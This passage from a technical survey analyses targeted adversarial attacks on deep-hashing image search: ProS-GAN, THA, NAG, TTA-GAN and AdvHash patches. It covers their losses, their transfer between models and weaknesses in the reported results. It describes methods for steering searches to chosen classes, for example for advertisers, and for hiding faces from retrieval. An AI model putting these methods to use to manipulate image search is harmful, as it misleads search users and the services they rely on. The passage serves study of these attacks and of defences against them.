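sj is 1 if training image j shares at least one label with the target and 0 otherwise, and the three α values are weights. The first term is the pairwise likelihood from DPSH. It positions the label's code relative to the images' codes much as DPSH does for an image's code, except that the other codes are fixed. The second term is a quantization loss. The third makes the network keep enough information in its features to recover the label, so the generator receives a useful description of the target.

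The anchor code takes only images with the target label into account, whereas the first term of this loss also counts unrelated images. Suppose three toasters and three kettles have these 4-bit codes:

toasters: (+, +, +, −), (+, +, −, +), (+, −, +, +)
kettles: (+, +, +, +) for all three

The majority code of the toasters is (+, +, +, +). It differs from each toaster in one bit and matches every kettle exactly, so a search with it returns the kettles first. The code (+, −, −, −) is two bits from each toaster but three from each kettle, so a search with it returns the toasters first. The first term of the loss, without its weight, is about 7.3 for the majority code and 3.0 for (+, −, −, −), the lowest value among the 16 possible codes. Training would therefore push PrototypeNet toward (+, −, −, −).

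In the derivative of the loss, each relevant image pulls hp towards its own code with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(Θj), where σ is the logistic function, and each unrelated image pushes hp away with a strength proportional to σ(Θj). Relevant images already close to hp and unrelated images far from it therefore have little influence, while an unrelated image close to hp has a lot. At the start, hp is near zero, so all the strengths are nearly equal and the overall pull is roughly proportional to the sum of the relevant codes minus the sum of the unrelated ones. Yuan and colleagues later computed the same kind of vote directly, without training a network.

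PrototypeNet can also help when a label combination has few examples. If only two images have exactly the labels dog, bicycle and umbrella, DHTA's vote is tied at every bit where the two codes disagree, and the bit becomes +1 regardless of its usual value for images of dogs or bicycles. PrototypeNet learns from every image that contains a dog, a bicycle or an umbrella. Because it takes the label as input, it can output a code even for a combination that no training image has.

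An image that shares only one of the three labels counts as much as one that shares all of them, so the prototype code may drift towards whichever label is most common. The usual t-MAP counts a match on any one label as correct, so it would not reveal this drift.

### The generator and its losses

The generator is an encoder-decoder network, which compresses its input to a smaller set of features and expands them back to a full-size picture. ProS-GAN enlarges the semantic representation of the target label to the dimensions of the image and stacks the two together as input. The generator can therefore produce different changes to the same photograph for different targets. Its loss adds three terms, each with a weight. Leaving out constant factors, they are

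L_ham = −(1/K) · bp·tanh(f(x'))
L_rec = ‖x' − x‖²
L_adv = ‖D(x') − [yt, 0]‖²

L_ham is DHTA's loss with the prototype code in place of the anchor code. L_rec, the reconstruction loss, keeps the changed image x' close to the original. L_adv depends on the discriminator D.

The discriminator has one output per class and one more for whether the image is real (0) or generated (1). On MS COCO, with 80 classes, that makes 81 outputs. It trains on

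L_dis = ½ · (‖D(x) − [y, 0]‖² + ‖D(x') − [yt, 1]‖²),

where y is the true label of the original image. The discriminator learns to report the original label and "real" for an untouched photograph, and the target label and "generated" for a changed one. The generator lowers L_adv by producing images for which the discriminator outputs "real" together with the target label. These two demands pull in different directions. The "real" output favours images without obvious signs of tampering, but the class outputs reward traces of the target class, and L_rec has to keep those traces faint.

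Each training round uses a batch of images and a batch of target labels to update PrototypeNet, then the generator, then the discriminator. The generator therefore trains on many pairings of image and target. Its gradients pass through the hashing model, so the attacker needs the parameters of that model, or of a surrogate, during training.

### White-box results

Wang and colleagues tested ProS-GAN on hashing models trained with DPSH on three backbones. The table gives t-MAP in per cent for attacks on the same model the attacker used to train the generator.

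| Dataset and backbone | Bits | Unmodified queries | DHTA | ProS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K, AlexNet | 12 | 62.83 | 82.26 | 84.89 |
| FLICKR-25K, AlexNet | 32 | 62.61 | 84.08 | 81.99 |
| FLICKR-25K, VGG-11 | 12 | 63.58 | 86.27 | 89.05 |
| FLICKR-25K, VGG-11 | 32 | 63.49 | 88.35 | 91.10 |
| FLICKR-25K, ResNet-18 | 12 | 63.23 | 85.48 | 87.95 |
| FLICKR-25K, ResNet-18 | 32 | 63.20 | 87.80 | 88.19 |
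| MS COCO, AlexNet | 12 | 42.41 | 57.05 | 66.26 |
| MS COCO, AlexNet | 32 | 43.24 | 58.35 | 69.41 |
| MS COCO, VGG-11 | 12 | 42.33 | 59.85 | 66.22 |
| MS COCO, VGG-11 | 32 | 42.67 | 63.22 | 71.65 |
| MS COCO, ResNet-18 | 12 | 42.40 | 61.88 | 70.27 |
| MS COCO, ResNet-18 | 32 | 42.85 | 65.42 | 72.95 |

The clean baselines are high, so a score near 90% on FLICKR-25K is a gain of only 25 to 28 points. ProS-GAN beat DHTA by 6 to 11 points on MS COCO but by less than 3 on FLICKR-25K, where it lost one comparison, AlexNet at 32 bits. On NUS-WIDE with VGG-11, it reached 77.73%, 78.21%, 78.25% and 78.75% at 12, 24, 32 and 48 bits, 2.6 to 3.7 points above DHTA. MS COCO has the most classes of the three datasets, and its images combine labels in many ways, so a code learned from partly matching images can help most there.

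One pass through a network can match thousands of gradient steps on the individual image. This is surprising because a generator has to find changes that work across all its training images, while DHTA can fit every pixel to a single image. The better target code probably makes up for this, but the attacks also had different limits. Wang and colleagues capped P2P and DHTA at 8/255 per pixel value and constrained the generator only through the reconstruction loss.

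### Transfer to other hashing models

Images made for one hashing model worked almost as well on models that differed only in code length. On NUS-WIDE, images that the generator made for a 12-bit VGG-11 model scored between 76.05% and 76.27% on the 24-, 32- and 48-bit models, against roughly 78% to 79% for images made for those models. DHTA's images also transferred, with scores 1 to 3 points lower. This is a mild test because the models shared an architecture and a dataset.

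Changing the backbone is harder. The next table gives the t-MAP points gained over unmodified queries, with 12-bit codes throughout.

| Surrogate → attacked model | FLICKR-25K, DHTA | FLICKR-25K, ProS-GAN | MS COCO, DHTA | MS COCO, ProS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → VGG-11 | 4.1 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| AlexNet → ResNet-18 | 4.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 | 11.8 |
| VGG-11 → AlexNet | 1.9 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
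| VGG-11 → ResNet-18 | 9.1 | 18.7 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-18 → AlexNet | 0.7 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-18 → VGG-11 | 2.6 | 12.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

DHTA gained less than 5 points in five of the six pairings on each dataset, and barely changed the score on ResNet-18 → AlexNet. ProS-GAN gained 11 to 19 points on FLICKR-25K and 7 to 14 on MS COCO, compared with 22 to 28 when it attacked the model it had trained on. ProS-GAN probably transfers better because its generator cannot rely on quirks of one image, and the discriminator's class outputs push it towards features of the target class that other networks also recognise. However, the tests did not use a shared cap on pixel changes, so some or all of its advantage could come from changing the images more.

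### Do the images look altered?

Attacks that use generators are often criticised for leaving visible artefacts in their images. *DiffHash*, for example, presents diffusion models as producing better images than GANs, the family that includes ProS-GAN. Wang and colleagues, who developed ProS-GAN, show examples from all three datasets and describe the changed images as almost the same as the originals, but this is their own judgement of a few pictures.

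The reconstruction loss does not rule out the complaint, because it penalises the total squared change, which limits the average change but not the largest change to any one pixel value. On a scale of 0 to 255, changing every value by 8 gives a mean squared change of 64. Changing only 1% of the values by 80 also gives 64. In a 224 × 224 image, 1% of the pixels is about a 22 × 22 square, and a change of 80 there would be easy to see. An average measure of visibility, such as the root-mean-square difference that Bai and colleagues used, is the same for both images. Squaring does penalise large changes heavily, which discourages such a patch but does not prevent it.

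An attacker can strictly limit how much each pixel changes by clipping the generator's output. Under the 8/255 limit in the *DiffHash* comparison, ProS-GAN reached 67.01%, 74.31% and 69.37% on NUS-WIDE at 16, 32 and 64 bits, compared with 26% to 27% for unmodified queries. If the limit applied to ProS-GAN's images in the same way as to the other methods' images, ProS-GAN does not need conspicuous changes to work.

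### THA: the prototype code without the generator

Two months after ProS-GAN, much of the same team published a second attack, which later papers call THA, in *Targeted Attack and Defense for Deep Hashing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). It again trains a PrototypeNet to turn the target label into a prototype code that is close to the codes of relevant labels and far from those of irrelevant ones. It then changes each image to minimise the Hamming distance between the image's code and the prototype code. The paper also proposes the first defence for deep hashing.

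THA is in effect DHTA with a learned code in place of the vote. Its only trained network produces a code, although *DiffHash* groups it with the generative attacks. THA needs far less training than ProS-GAN, whose generator takes a few hours to train according to Wang and colleagues, but it has to optimise each image separately. Comparing THA with DHTA shows the effect of the choice of code, and comparing it with ProS-GAN mostly shows the effect of the generator.

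Yuan and colleagues ran all three attacks on models trained with a scheme called DPH, following the original papers and their released code. They gave each query a random target label that shared no class with its own.

| t-MAP (%) | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K, DHTA | 82.98 | 83.51 | 83.67 | 83.94 |
| FLICKR-25K, THA | 86.80 | 87.84 | 86.94 | 86.73 |
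| FLICKR-25K, ProS-GAN | 73.06 | 66.44 | 62.34 | 87.15 |
| NUS-WIDE, DHTA | 69.10 | 70.92 | 71.03 | 70.93 |
| NUS-WIDE, THA | 69.78 | 72.98 | 73.90 | 70.29 |
| NUS-WIDE, ProS-GAN | 72.33 | 74.29 | 73.96 | 72.30 |
| MS COCO, DHTA | 52.57 | 53.38 | 53.23 | 52.34 |
| MS COCO, THA | 53.18 | 52.88 | 47.80 | 37.63 |
| MS COCO, ProS-GAN | 33.02 | 33.30 | 31.63 | 31.28 |

On NUS-WIDE, ProS-GAN kept its lead over DHTA. On MS COCO, where it had done best in its own paper, it trailed DHTA by about 20 points.

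Yuan and colleagues also searched with the target codes themselves, which gives the score an attack would reach if every image hashed exactly to its target code. On FLICKR-25K at 16 to 48 bits, the prototype codes of both methods scored 86% to 88%, above the 83% to 84% of the anchor codes. THA's images reached the prototype codes, but the generator's images did not. On MS COCO, the prototype codes were worse than the anchor codes at every length, so PrototypeNet had failed there, and the generator's images scored lower still. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's sensitivity to its parameters and the difficulty of fitting the prototype network to 80 classes.

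ProS-GAN also had a weak effect in a test by Wang and colleagues, who measured ordinary MAP, scored against the query's own label, on DPH models with an AlexNet backbone. On MS COCO, ProS-GAN lowered MAP only from 57–58% to 52–54%, while DHTA lowered it to 18–19%. Under ProS-GAN, most queries still returned roughly what they would have returned without an attack. Careless use of a rival's method is an unlikely explanation, because Wang is also first author of the ProS-GAN paper and a co-author of the comparison by Yuan and colleagues.

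*DiffHash* got the opposite result on MS COCO with a CSQ model and a ResNet-50 backbone. ProS-GAN scored 34.67%, 55.71% and 50.21% at 16, 32 and 64 bits, and THA scored 38.95%, 51.71% and 32.51%, while DHTA stayed near 30%. The swings between code lengths again suggest unstable training. The gap between THA and DHTA is also suspicious. The two attacks differ mainly in their target codes, yet the gap is 21 to 40 points on NUS-WIDE in *DiffHash* and never more than 3 in the test by Yuan and colleagues. The experiments use different hashing schemes and choose target labels differently, and either could explain some of this.

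*Targeted Adversarial Attack Against Deep Cross-Modal Hashing Retrieval* (2023) extends the prototype code from image-to-image search to systems that match images with text. Its network, like PrototypeNet, produces a prototype code for the target and reconstructs the category label.

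## A targeted attack designed for models the attacker cannot see: NAG, 2021

DHTA and ProS-GAN use the gradients of a model the attacker can access, and their transfer to other models was tested afterwards. Xiao and Wang designed noise-induced adversarial generation (NAG, CVPR 2021) from the start for models the attacker cannot see. NAG adds random noise to the image at every optimisation step, so that the finished image still hashes close to the target after a slight disturbance.

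### Why targeted images rarely carry over

Xiao and Wang first measured how well existing methods transfer. They made targeted images on a hashing model with a ResNet152 backbone, trained on ImageNet, and used them to search with a ResNet50 model that returned every image whose hash code was within 5 bits of the query's. They tried FGSM, PGD, diversity inputs (DI), which applies a random geometric transformation to the image at each step, and a version of DI with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients forward. Fewer than 1% of the images retrieved the target class from the ResNet50 model, compared with a success rate of around 10% in attacks on ordinary classifiers.

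A classifier always picks one of its classes, so slightly raising the target class's output may be enough to change its answer. A hashing model, however, can give an image a code that isn't close to any class. Two HashNet models can also give toasters unrelated codes, as explained above, so an attacker cannot reuse one model's target code on another. Both networks have to recognize the changed image as a toaster, so that each gives it its own code for toasters.

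PGD does nothing to ensure this. It follows the surrogate's gradient, making thousands of tiny pixel changes, many of which depend on quirks of that network's weights. If the two networks' gradients are perpendicular, a step against the surrogate's gradient lowers the surrogate's loss but, to first order, does not lower the hidden model's.

The gap between hashing models and classifiers may be smaller than the first test suggests. In their supplement, Xiao and Wang attacked eight classifiers, and PGD reached its target on hidden classifiers only 0.93% of the time on average. Adding momentum and random transformations raised this to 4.19%. Plain PGD is thus poor at targeted transfer in general, and the methods that improve it on classifiers help much less on hashing models.

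### Pairs that are already fairly close

In most of the successful transfers, the unmodified image was already 10 to 20 bits from the target image on the surrogate. Xiao and Wang call an image and its target a vulnerable pair if this distance is more than 5 bits (the retrieval radius) but no more than 18, and a normal pair otherwise.

After a PGD attack, images from vulnerable pairs were on average about 16 bits from their targets on the hidden model, compared with about 25 for normal pairs. Even 16 bits is well outside the radius, so most attacks on vulnerable pairs still fail. But an attacker can compute which pairs are vulnerable without access to the hidden model, and so can choose the pairs most likely to work.

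### Random noise as a test of transfer

Each successful adversarial image lies in a region of slightly different images that also reach the target. Xiao and Wang conjecture that a larger region makes transfer more likely, because two models are more likely to share part of it. Images have too many dimensions to compute the region's size directly, so they estimate it by adding random noise to a set of adversarial images and counting how many still reach the target on the surrogate. They make the noise perpendicular to the adversarial change, so that the noise neither strengthens nor cancels that change, and use a binary search to find the highest noise level at which a fixed fraction of the images still reach the target.

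The table gives the white-box success rate, in per cent, at a budget of 16 on the scale of 0 to 255.

| Largest noise value | 0 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.7 | 93.2 | 69.5 | 24.0 | 4.5 |
| DI | 95.7 | 93.3 | 76.6 | 29.0 | 6.0 |
| DI with momentum | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 96.5 | 38.6 |

Without noise, the three attacks perform almost equally well. At a noise level of 32, PGD works on a quarter of the images and DI with momentum works on nearly all of them. Xiao and Wang found that this ranking generally matched how well the methods transferred in their first test. This is weak evidence for the conjecture because it comes from a handful of attacks and one pair of networks.

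### The objective and the update rule

NAG makes tolerance to noise a condition of the attack. For an image x and a target image xt, it solves

minimise d(h(x'), h(xt)) subject to ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε and E[d(h(x' + r), h(xt))] ≤ 5.

Here r is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and E is the average over many draws. The changed image's code must be as close as possible to the target's, and its noisy copies must on average stay within the retrieval radius. To get a gradient, Xiao and Wang compute the distances on the network's real-valued outputs.

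Gradient descent cannot enforce the second condition directly, so NAG adds it to the loss with a weight λ:

L = d(x', xt) + λ · (E[d(x' + r, xt)] − 5).

At each step, it updates the image and then the weight, with step size s:

x' ← clip(x' − s · sign(∇L))
λ ← λ + s · (E[d(x' + r, xt)] − 5)

The clipping step is the same as in PGD. The paper puts a plus sign before the image step, but reducing the distance requires a minus sign. The weight λ starts at 1, rises while the noisy copies are on average more than 5 bits from the target, and falls when they are closer.

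Suppose two candidate images, A and B, are both 2 bits from the target on the surrogate, so PGD rates them equally. The noisy copies of A are 12 bits away on average, and those of B are 4 bits away. With λ = 1, NAG's loss is 2 + (12 − 5) = 9 for A and 2 + (4 − 5) = 1 for B. If the attack is at A, λ also rises from 1 to 8 with a step size of 1, so the next step is weighted mostly toward bringing the noisy copies closer to the target.

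Averaging over noise also smooths the loss. The surrogate's weights might accidentally produce a dip that exists only for one exact combination of pixel values. Averaging nearly removes such a dip but preserves a broad one.

Computing the exact average would take infinitely many samples, so NAG estimates it from M noisy copies per step. Xiao and Wang report that M = 1, 4 and 8 all worked well. With one copy, each step needs two passes through the surrogate, where PGD needs one. NAG repeats the whole optimisation for several noise levels σ, applies the binary search described above to each result, and keeps the image that tolerates the most noise. The search is necessary because minimising the weighted loss does not guarantee that an image meets the condition.

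### What the attacker has to know

Xiao and Wang define the attacker as someone with no prior knowledge of the hidden model and no access to it. Their experiments give the attacker more information than this, because all six networks are HashNet models for the same 100 ImageNet classes. The surrogate therefore shares the hidden model's hashing scheme and labels, and Xiao and Wang describe only one training set in their setup. The main transfer results vary only the backbone.

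Once the surrogate is trained, NAG needs no labels, only one image of the target class. It also does not need the hidden model's code length, because it only compares codes from the surrogate. Like P2P, it aims at a single image's code, so it has the same risk that the image is a bad example of its class. Building a good surrogate is harder than running the attack, and the results do not show how NAG performs if the attacker guesses the wrong hashing scheme or has different training images.

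### Results on six backbones

The six models had retrieval accuracies between 64.2% and 77.5%. Xiao and Wang paired 500 test images with one target image from each of the 100 classes, discarded pairs that were already within 5 bits, and sampled equal numbers of vulnerable and normal pairs. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32, compared with 8 in most work on hashing, and ran 32 steps of size 1. An attack counted as a success if the changed image retrieved at least 10 images of the target class within 5 bits.

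The table gives success rates on vulnerable pairs as percentages, first for PGD and then for NAG. Each row is a surrogate and each column is a hidden model.

| PGD / NAG | ResNet101 | ResNet152 | ResNeXt101 | SE-ResNet50 | ResNet34 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | – | 12.3 / 22.3 | 11.5 / 14.4 | 1.5 / 5.4 | 14.2 / 18.2 | 2.4 / 4.7 |
| ResNet152 | 13.6 / 24.5 | – | 4.9 / 12.5 | 3.3 / 6.6 | 9.3 / 15.1 | 4.9 / 8.4 |
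| ResNeXt101 | 11.9 / 21.5 | 11.6 / 21.3 | – | 9.2 / 15.5 | 19.0 / 26.5 | 3.6 / 6.1 |
| SE-ResNet50 | 8.4 / 11.8 | 9.9 / 20.5 | 10.1 / 20.1 | – | 15.0 / 18.6 | 3.5 / 6.2 |
| ResNet34 | 12.9 / 24.1 | 8.8 / 22.2 | 17.8 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 11.0 | – | 5.7 / 9.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 20.2 / 32.0 | 30.0 / 19.4 | 17.5 / 23.2 | 9.8 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 27.5 | – |

NAG averaged 16.85%, compared with 11.05% for PGD and 11.61% for DI with momentum. It beat PGD in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception is DenseNet161 → ResNet152, where it scored 19.4% against PGD's 30.0%. On the surrogate itself, NAG succeeded on at least 98.7% of vulnerable pairs, so the noise condition barely reduced its success there.

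DenseNet161 was the hardest model to attack with images made on other models. NAG averaged about 7% against it and 10% against SE-ResNet50, the next hardest. Xiao and Wang write that attacks transfer better within the ResNet family. The poor results against DenseNet161 fit this, but the highest rate in the table, 32.0%, came from images made on DenseNet161 and used against ResNet101.

The small gain for DI with momentum fits poorly with the theory behind NAG. At a budget of 32 and a noise level of 64, 70.2% of that method's images still worked on the surrogate, compared with only 12.4% of PGD's, yet the two methods transferred almost equally well. Tolerance to noise seems to predict transfer only roughly at best, and NAG's advantage may come as much from smoother gradients during the optimisation as from the size of the region where it ends.

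Normal pairs are a much harder test. NAG's success rate averaged 1.82%, compared with 0.52% for PGD and 0.87% for DI with momentum, so an attacker who needs a particular image and a particular target category will usually fail. Half of NAG's total came from a single surrogate, ResNet152, which reached 14.4% against ResNet101. NAG never succeeded in 8 of the 30 combinations, including four of the five with DenseNet161 as the surrogate.

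An advertiser may not need a particular target category, so Xiao and Wang tried altering product advertisements and used the surrogate to choose which categories to target. An advertisement for beer or soda was closest to the lotion category, probably because most lotion pictures contain bottles, and a drinks advertisement with a dog in it was closest to Welsh springer spaniels. They found that targeting several categories meant including unrelated ones, such as leopards for a phone advertisement, and that attacks aimed at these were less likely to work.

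### What the success rates leave out

Xiao and Wang do not report a success rate for unmodified images. This matters for vulnerable pairs, because a pair 12 bits apart on the surrogate could already be 4 bits apart on the hidden model. FGSM images made on DenseNet161 succeeded for 7.9% of vulnerable pairs on DenseNet161 itself but for 12.9% on ResNet34, which is odd if the perturbation caused the successes. Some of those images may have retrieved the target class without any attack, in which case every method's true gain is smaller than its score. On normal pairs the success rate for unmodified images must be close to zero, because FGSM scored 0.0% in nearly every combination.

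The rates also cannot be converted into t-MAP. A changed image that is 8 bits from the toasters and further from everything else would count as a failure here because the toasters are outside the radius, but a search for the 1,000 nearest images would list toasters first. Conversely, a search that returns 10 toasters among several hundred other images would count as a success.

### Other uses of the noise idea

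NAG helped much less on ordinary classifiers. In the supplement, it averaged 4.69%, about the same as DI with momentum. With DenseNet161 as the surrogate, it reached at most 1.0% and was below DI with momentum on every hidden model. Xiao and Wang observed that classifiers are less sensitive to random noise than hashing models, and suggest that noise injection therefore has less to correct.

They also tested an attack that works by querying the hidden model. The untargeted version succeeded on more than 98% of images, but the targeted version succeeded on no more than 0.7%. Once a change moves the image into an empty part of the code space, a search with a fixed radius returns nothing, so the attacker can no longer tell how to adjust the image. A service that always returned the nearest images would give the attacker more information.

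Tolerance to noise could also make an attack harder to detect. A common defence blurs the query and checks whether its code changes. When Xiao and colleagues tested this on DHTA with a median filter, the check missed 54.3% of the targeted images on CIFAR-10 but only 13.4% of the untargeted ones. They attribute the difficulty of detecting targeted images to the larger number of gradient steps, which move the image deeper into the adversarial region. NAG's images should resist blurring for the same reason, though the tests did not include them. The full detector also checks for real-valued outputs suspiciously close to +1 and −1, which cut the DHTA misses on CIFAR-10 to 0.4%.

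### A generator trained for transfer: TTA-GAN

*Targeted Transferable Attack against Deep Hashing Retrieval* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTA-GAN, which combines NAG's aim with a generator like ProS-GAN's. The paper appeared at ACM Multimedia Asia that year, though later work sometimes cites it as 2024.

TTA-GAN trains a conditional generator together with a discriminator. Instead of the majority vote, it uses iterative anchor code optimization to find a code that represents the target label better. *Targeted Transferable Attack against Deep Hashing Retrieval* reports that this improves both white-box and transfer attacks. During training, TTA-GAN applies several transformations to the generated images before they reach the surrogate. Like NAG's noise, the transformations are meant to keep the attack from fitting one network too closely.

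An ensemble version attacks several surrogates together. A given bit means different things in different hashing models, so the attack cannot simply average their codes and presumably needs a separate anchor code for each surrogate.

Zhu and colleagues report better targeted transfer than the best earlier methods, but their abstract gives no numbers and doesn't name the datasets or backbones. Independent results are also scarce. Huang and Shen (2025), in *HUANG*, list TTA-GAN among the main targeted attacks on hashing but leave it out of their experimental comparison.

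## One patch or perturbation that sends many images to a chosen class: AdvHash and its successors, 2021 to 2024

DHTA, PTA and NAG compute a new change for every image, and ProS-GAN has to run its generator on each one. A single pattern that works on many images would be more useful to an advertiser who wants every search with a husky picture to return dog food. *AdvHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds such a pattern as an adversarial patch, a small area of altered pixels that covers part of the picture. According to its abstract, this was the first targeted attack on deep hashing to use a patch. Anyone can then paste the finished patch onto a picture with an image editor, without access to a hashing model.

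### From two sets of images to one target code

DHTA moves one query towards a set of target images. AdvHash has a set on both sides: many husky pictures, all carrying the same patch, have to move towards many toaster pictures. Hu and colleagues call this a set-to-set problem. If x1', …, xn' are the husky pictures with the patch on them and h1, …, hm are the codes of the toasters, the direct extension of DHTA's objective is

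minimise (1/nm) · Σi Σj d(h(xi'), hj).

With 100 huskies and nine toasters, that is an average over 900 distances. The sum becomes simpler because the toaster codes are the same for every husky. For any one husky, the best code to reach is the toasters' anchor code, as it was for Bai and colleagues, so all the huskies can aim at it. Hu and colleagues describe this step as turning the set-to-set problem into a set-to-point one. With the tanh substitution it becomes

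minimise −(1/nK) · Σi ha·tanh(αf(xi')),

which is DHTA's loss averaged over the source images.

The shortcut is slightly worse than the original double sum when the patch cannot get every bit right. Suppose all nine toasters have +1 at one position, while five have +1 and four have −1 at another. A husky with the wrong bit at the first position disagrees with nine toasters instead of none, but a husky with the wrong bit at the second disagrees with five instead of four. The anchor code counts the two errors equally, whereas the double sum would give the first nine times the weight. The difference is small if the toasters' codes are nearly identical. Tang, Ye and colleagues, in *Once and for All*, a 2024 paper on keeping faces out of search results, cite Hu and colleagues for the finding that HashNet clusters its codes less tightly than CSQ, so the difference is probably larger against HashNet.

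### Images that pull the patch in different directions

DHTA follows the gradient of one image. A patch has to work on many images, and their gradients can have opposite signs at the same patch pixel, so lightening that pixel may help on some images and hurt on others.

In an example with two husky pictures and two pixel values in the patch, picture A is already 4 bits from the anchor code and picture B is 24 bits away. A's loss falls fastest if the two values change in the proportions (+3, +1), and B's if they change in the proportions (−1, +1). These add up to (+2, +2), so an ordinary gradient step raises both values. Raising the first value helps A, which is already close to the anchor code, but moves B further from it.

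Hu and colleagues address this by weighting each training image's gradient in the sum. At each stage, they set the weight according to the distance between the image's code and the anchor code. They call the method product-based because this distance comes from the inner product of the two codes, not of two gradients. With weights of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the sum in the example becomes (−0.6, +1.0). The first value now goes down, as it must for B, and the second still goes up.

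The abstract describes this weighting without a formula and does not specify which images get the larger weights. Giving more weight to distant images is the natural choice, but some huskies may be far from the anchor because the model handles them badly, and a patch that concentrates on them may do worse on typical huskies. The team's implementation on GitHub, CGCL-codes' *AdvHash*, has a product threshold setting, which may separate images that are close enough to the anchor from those that are not.

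In the same implementation, the attacker samples codes from the database or the test set and computes an anchor code for every label. The attacker then chooses a target label, a file of training images from the source label, and a separate file of test images. The example command builds a patch that moves images from label 0 to label 1. Other settings control the fraction of the image the patch covers, the code length, and the number of iterations per mini-batch. The implementation supports CSQ and HashNet with ResNet50 or VGG16 backbones.

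One patch therefore covers one pair of labels, which Tang and colleagues call "class-wise" universality. In a dataset with 100 classes, sending every class to every other would take 100 × 99 = 9,900 patches, though sending all the others to one chosen class would take only 99. ProS-GAN needs one generator for all of these pairs.

### How a patch differs from a faint change

In the usual form of a patch attack, the patch replaces whatever lies beneath it:

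x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p,

where p holds the patch and m is 1 for the pixels under it and 0 elsewhere. The attack can change the pixels under the patch as much as it likes but cannot touch the rest. A whole-image perturbation is the opposite, because it changes every pixel and keeps each change below ε.

A patch over 5% of a 224 × 224 image covers about 2,500 pixels, or 7,500 colour values. If it changes these values by 100 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255, the total squared change is at least 75 million. Changing all 150,528 values in the image by 8 gives less than 10 million. By this measure the patch is a much larger change, though it leaves 95% of the image untouched.

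An opaque patch also looks the same in every picture. A convolutional network computes its early features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, so the early features in the patch's interior do not depend on the picture around it. This should help one patch work on many images. A faint perturbation is combined with the picture's own pixels everywhere, and its effect on the features varies more from image to image.

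The drawback of a patch is that people can see it, so an attacker has to pass it off as a logo or sticker. A moderator who has seen it once can look for it in other pictures. A patch may also hide something that matters, such as the product in an advertisement.

### What the patch achieved

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues call the attack highly effective against two hashing schemes but give no figures. Tang and colleagues later compared AdvHash with their own method, UTAP, on photographs of 28 people from each of two face collections, CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2. They adapted AdvHash by aiming each person's patch at the opposite of that person's code, with every bit flipped, instead of at another person's code, and then adding the patches together. Their results therefore measure how well the patch hides a person, using ordinary MAP on the first 300 results rather than t-MAP.

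The table gives MAP for CSQ models, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Tang and colleagues computed the patches on the 64-bit models, without using the 32-bit models, which have the same backbone.

| MAP (%) | 64 bits, unmodified | 64 bits, AdvHash | 32 bits, unmodified | 32 bits, AdvHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, ResNet34 | 91.13 | 8.60 | 91.23 | 45.89 |
| CASIA-WebFace, ResNet50 | 91.06 | 5.67 | 90.72 | 80.21 |
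| CASIA-WebFace, VGG16 | 89.50 | 3.53 | 87.61 | 16.87 |
| CASIA-WebFace, VGG19 | 86.33 | 6.38 | 86.59 | 11.82 |
| VGGFace2, ResNet34 | 95.99 | 39.45 | 95.91 | 82.31 |
| VGGFace2, ResNet50 | 95.18 | 21.55 | 95.61 | 82.09 |
| VGGFace2, VGG16 | 95.37 | 4.02 | 94.19 | 11.20 |
| VGGFace2, VGG19 | 93.27 | 3.93 | 93.95 | 34.12 |

In the white-box tests, six of the eight scores fell below 9%. If each of the 28 people has about the same number of photographs, a randomly ordered list would score 5% or 6%, so the attack had little room to do better in most cases. The two exceptions were the ResNet models on VGGFace2. Tang and colleagues plotted the ResNet34 codes for that dataset and found that the codes of attacked images were hard to tell from those of the originals.

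Changing only the code length undid most of the attack on the ResNet50 models, whose MAP returned to 80% or more, but the MAP of the VGG16 models stayed below 17%. ProS-GAN and DHTA had lost only a few points in a similar test that used a different backbone and ordinary photographs.

Transferring patches between backbones was harder still. The next table shows how many MAP points 64-bit CSQ models lost to patches made on a different backbone, first for CASIA-WebFace and then for VGGFace2. Rows are surrogate models and columns are attacked models.

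| Points lost | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | – | 1.9 / 2.2 | 9.5 / 6.3 | 22.2 / 14.8 |
| ResNet50 | 4.7 / 4.0 | – | 9.7 / 9.3 | 20.7 / 31.8 |
| VGG16 | 4.2 / 3.7 | 1.9 / 2.8 | – | 36.0 / 41.3 |
| VGG19 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 1.6 / 2.4 | 19.8 / 13.3 | – |

The ResNet models lost less than 5 points with every surrogate, including the other ResNet. VGG19 lost at least 14 points to every patch, including those from ResNets. It may be easy to disturb, in which case a meaningless patch of the same size would have lowered its score too. The experiment did not test one, so the figures for VGG19 probably overstate how well the attack itself transfers.

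Tang and colleagues also tested patches made for one hashing scheme on another, using CASIA-WebFace, and concluded that AdvHash transfers notably worse from HashNet to CSQ than from CSQ to HashNet. The raw scores exaggerate the difference because HashNet models score much lower than CSQ models even when unmodified. With a ResNet50 backbone, patches from the CSQ model lowered the HashNet model's score from 64.77% to 52.01%, a loss of 13 points, while patches from the HashNet model lowered the CSQ model's score from 91.06% to 75.62%, a loss of 15. With VGG16, the losses were 34 and 48 points, in the same order. As a share of the unmodified score, the losses are close, so neither direction is clearly worse.

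The test may have put AdvHash at a disadvantage in two ways. Tang and colleagues suggest that adding up the patches may have overfitted the result to one network. The original attack builds a separate patch for each pair of labels, so it may transfer better than the summed version tested here. Tang and colleagues also write that they clipped all perturbations to 16/255. If they also clipped the patches, which they set to a scale of 0.05, the patches they tested were far fainter than ordinary visible ones.

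### Whole-image perturbations aimed at a label

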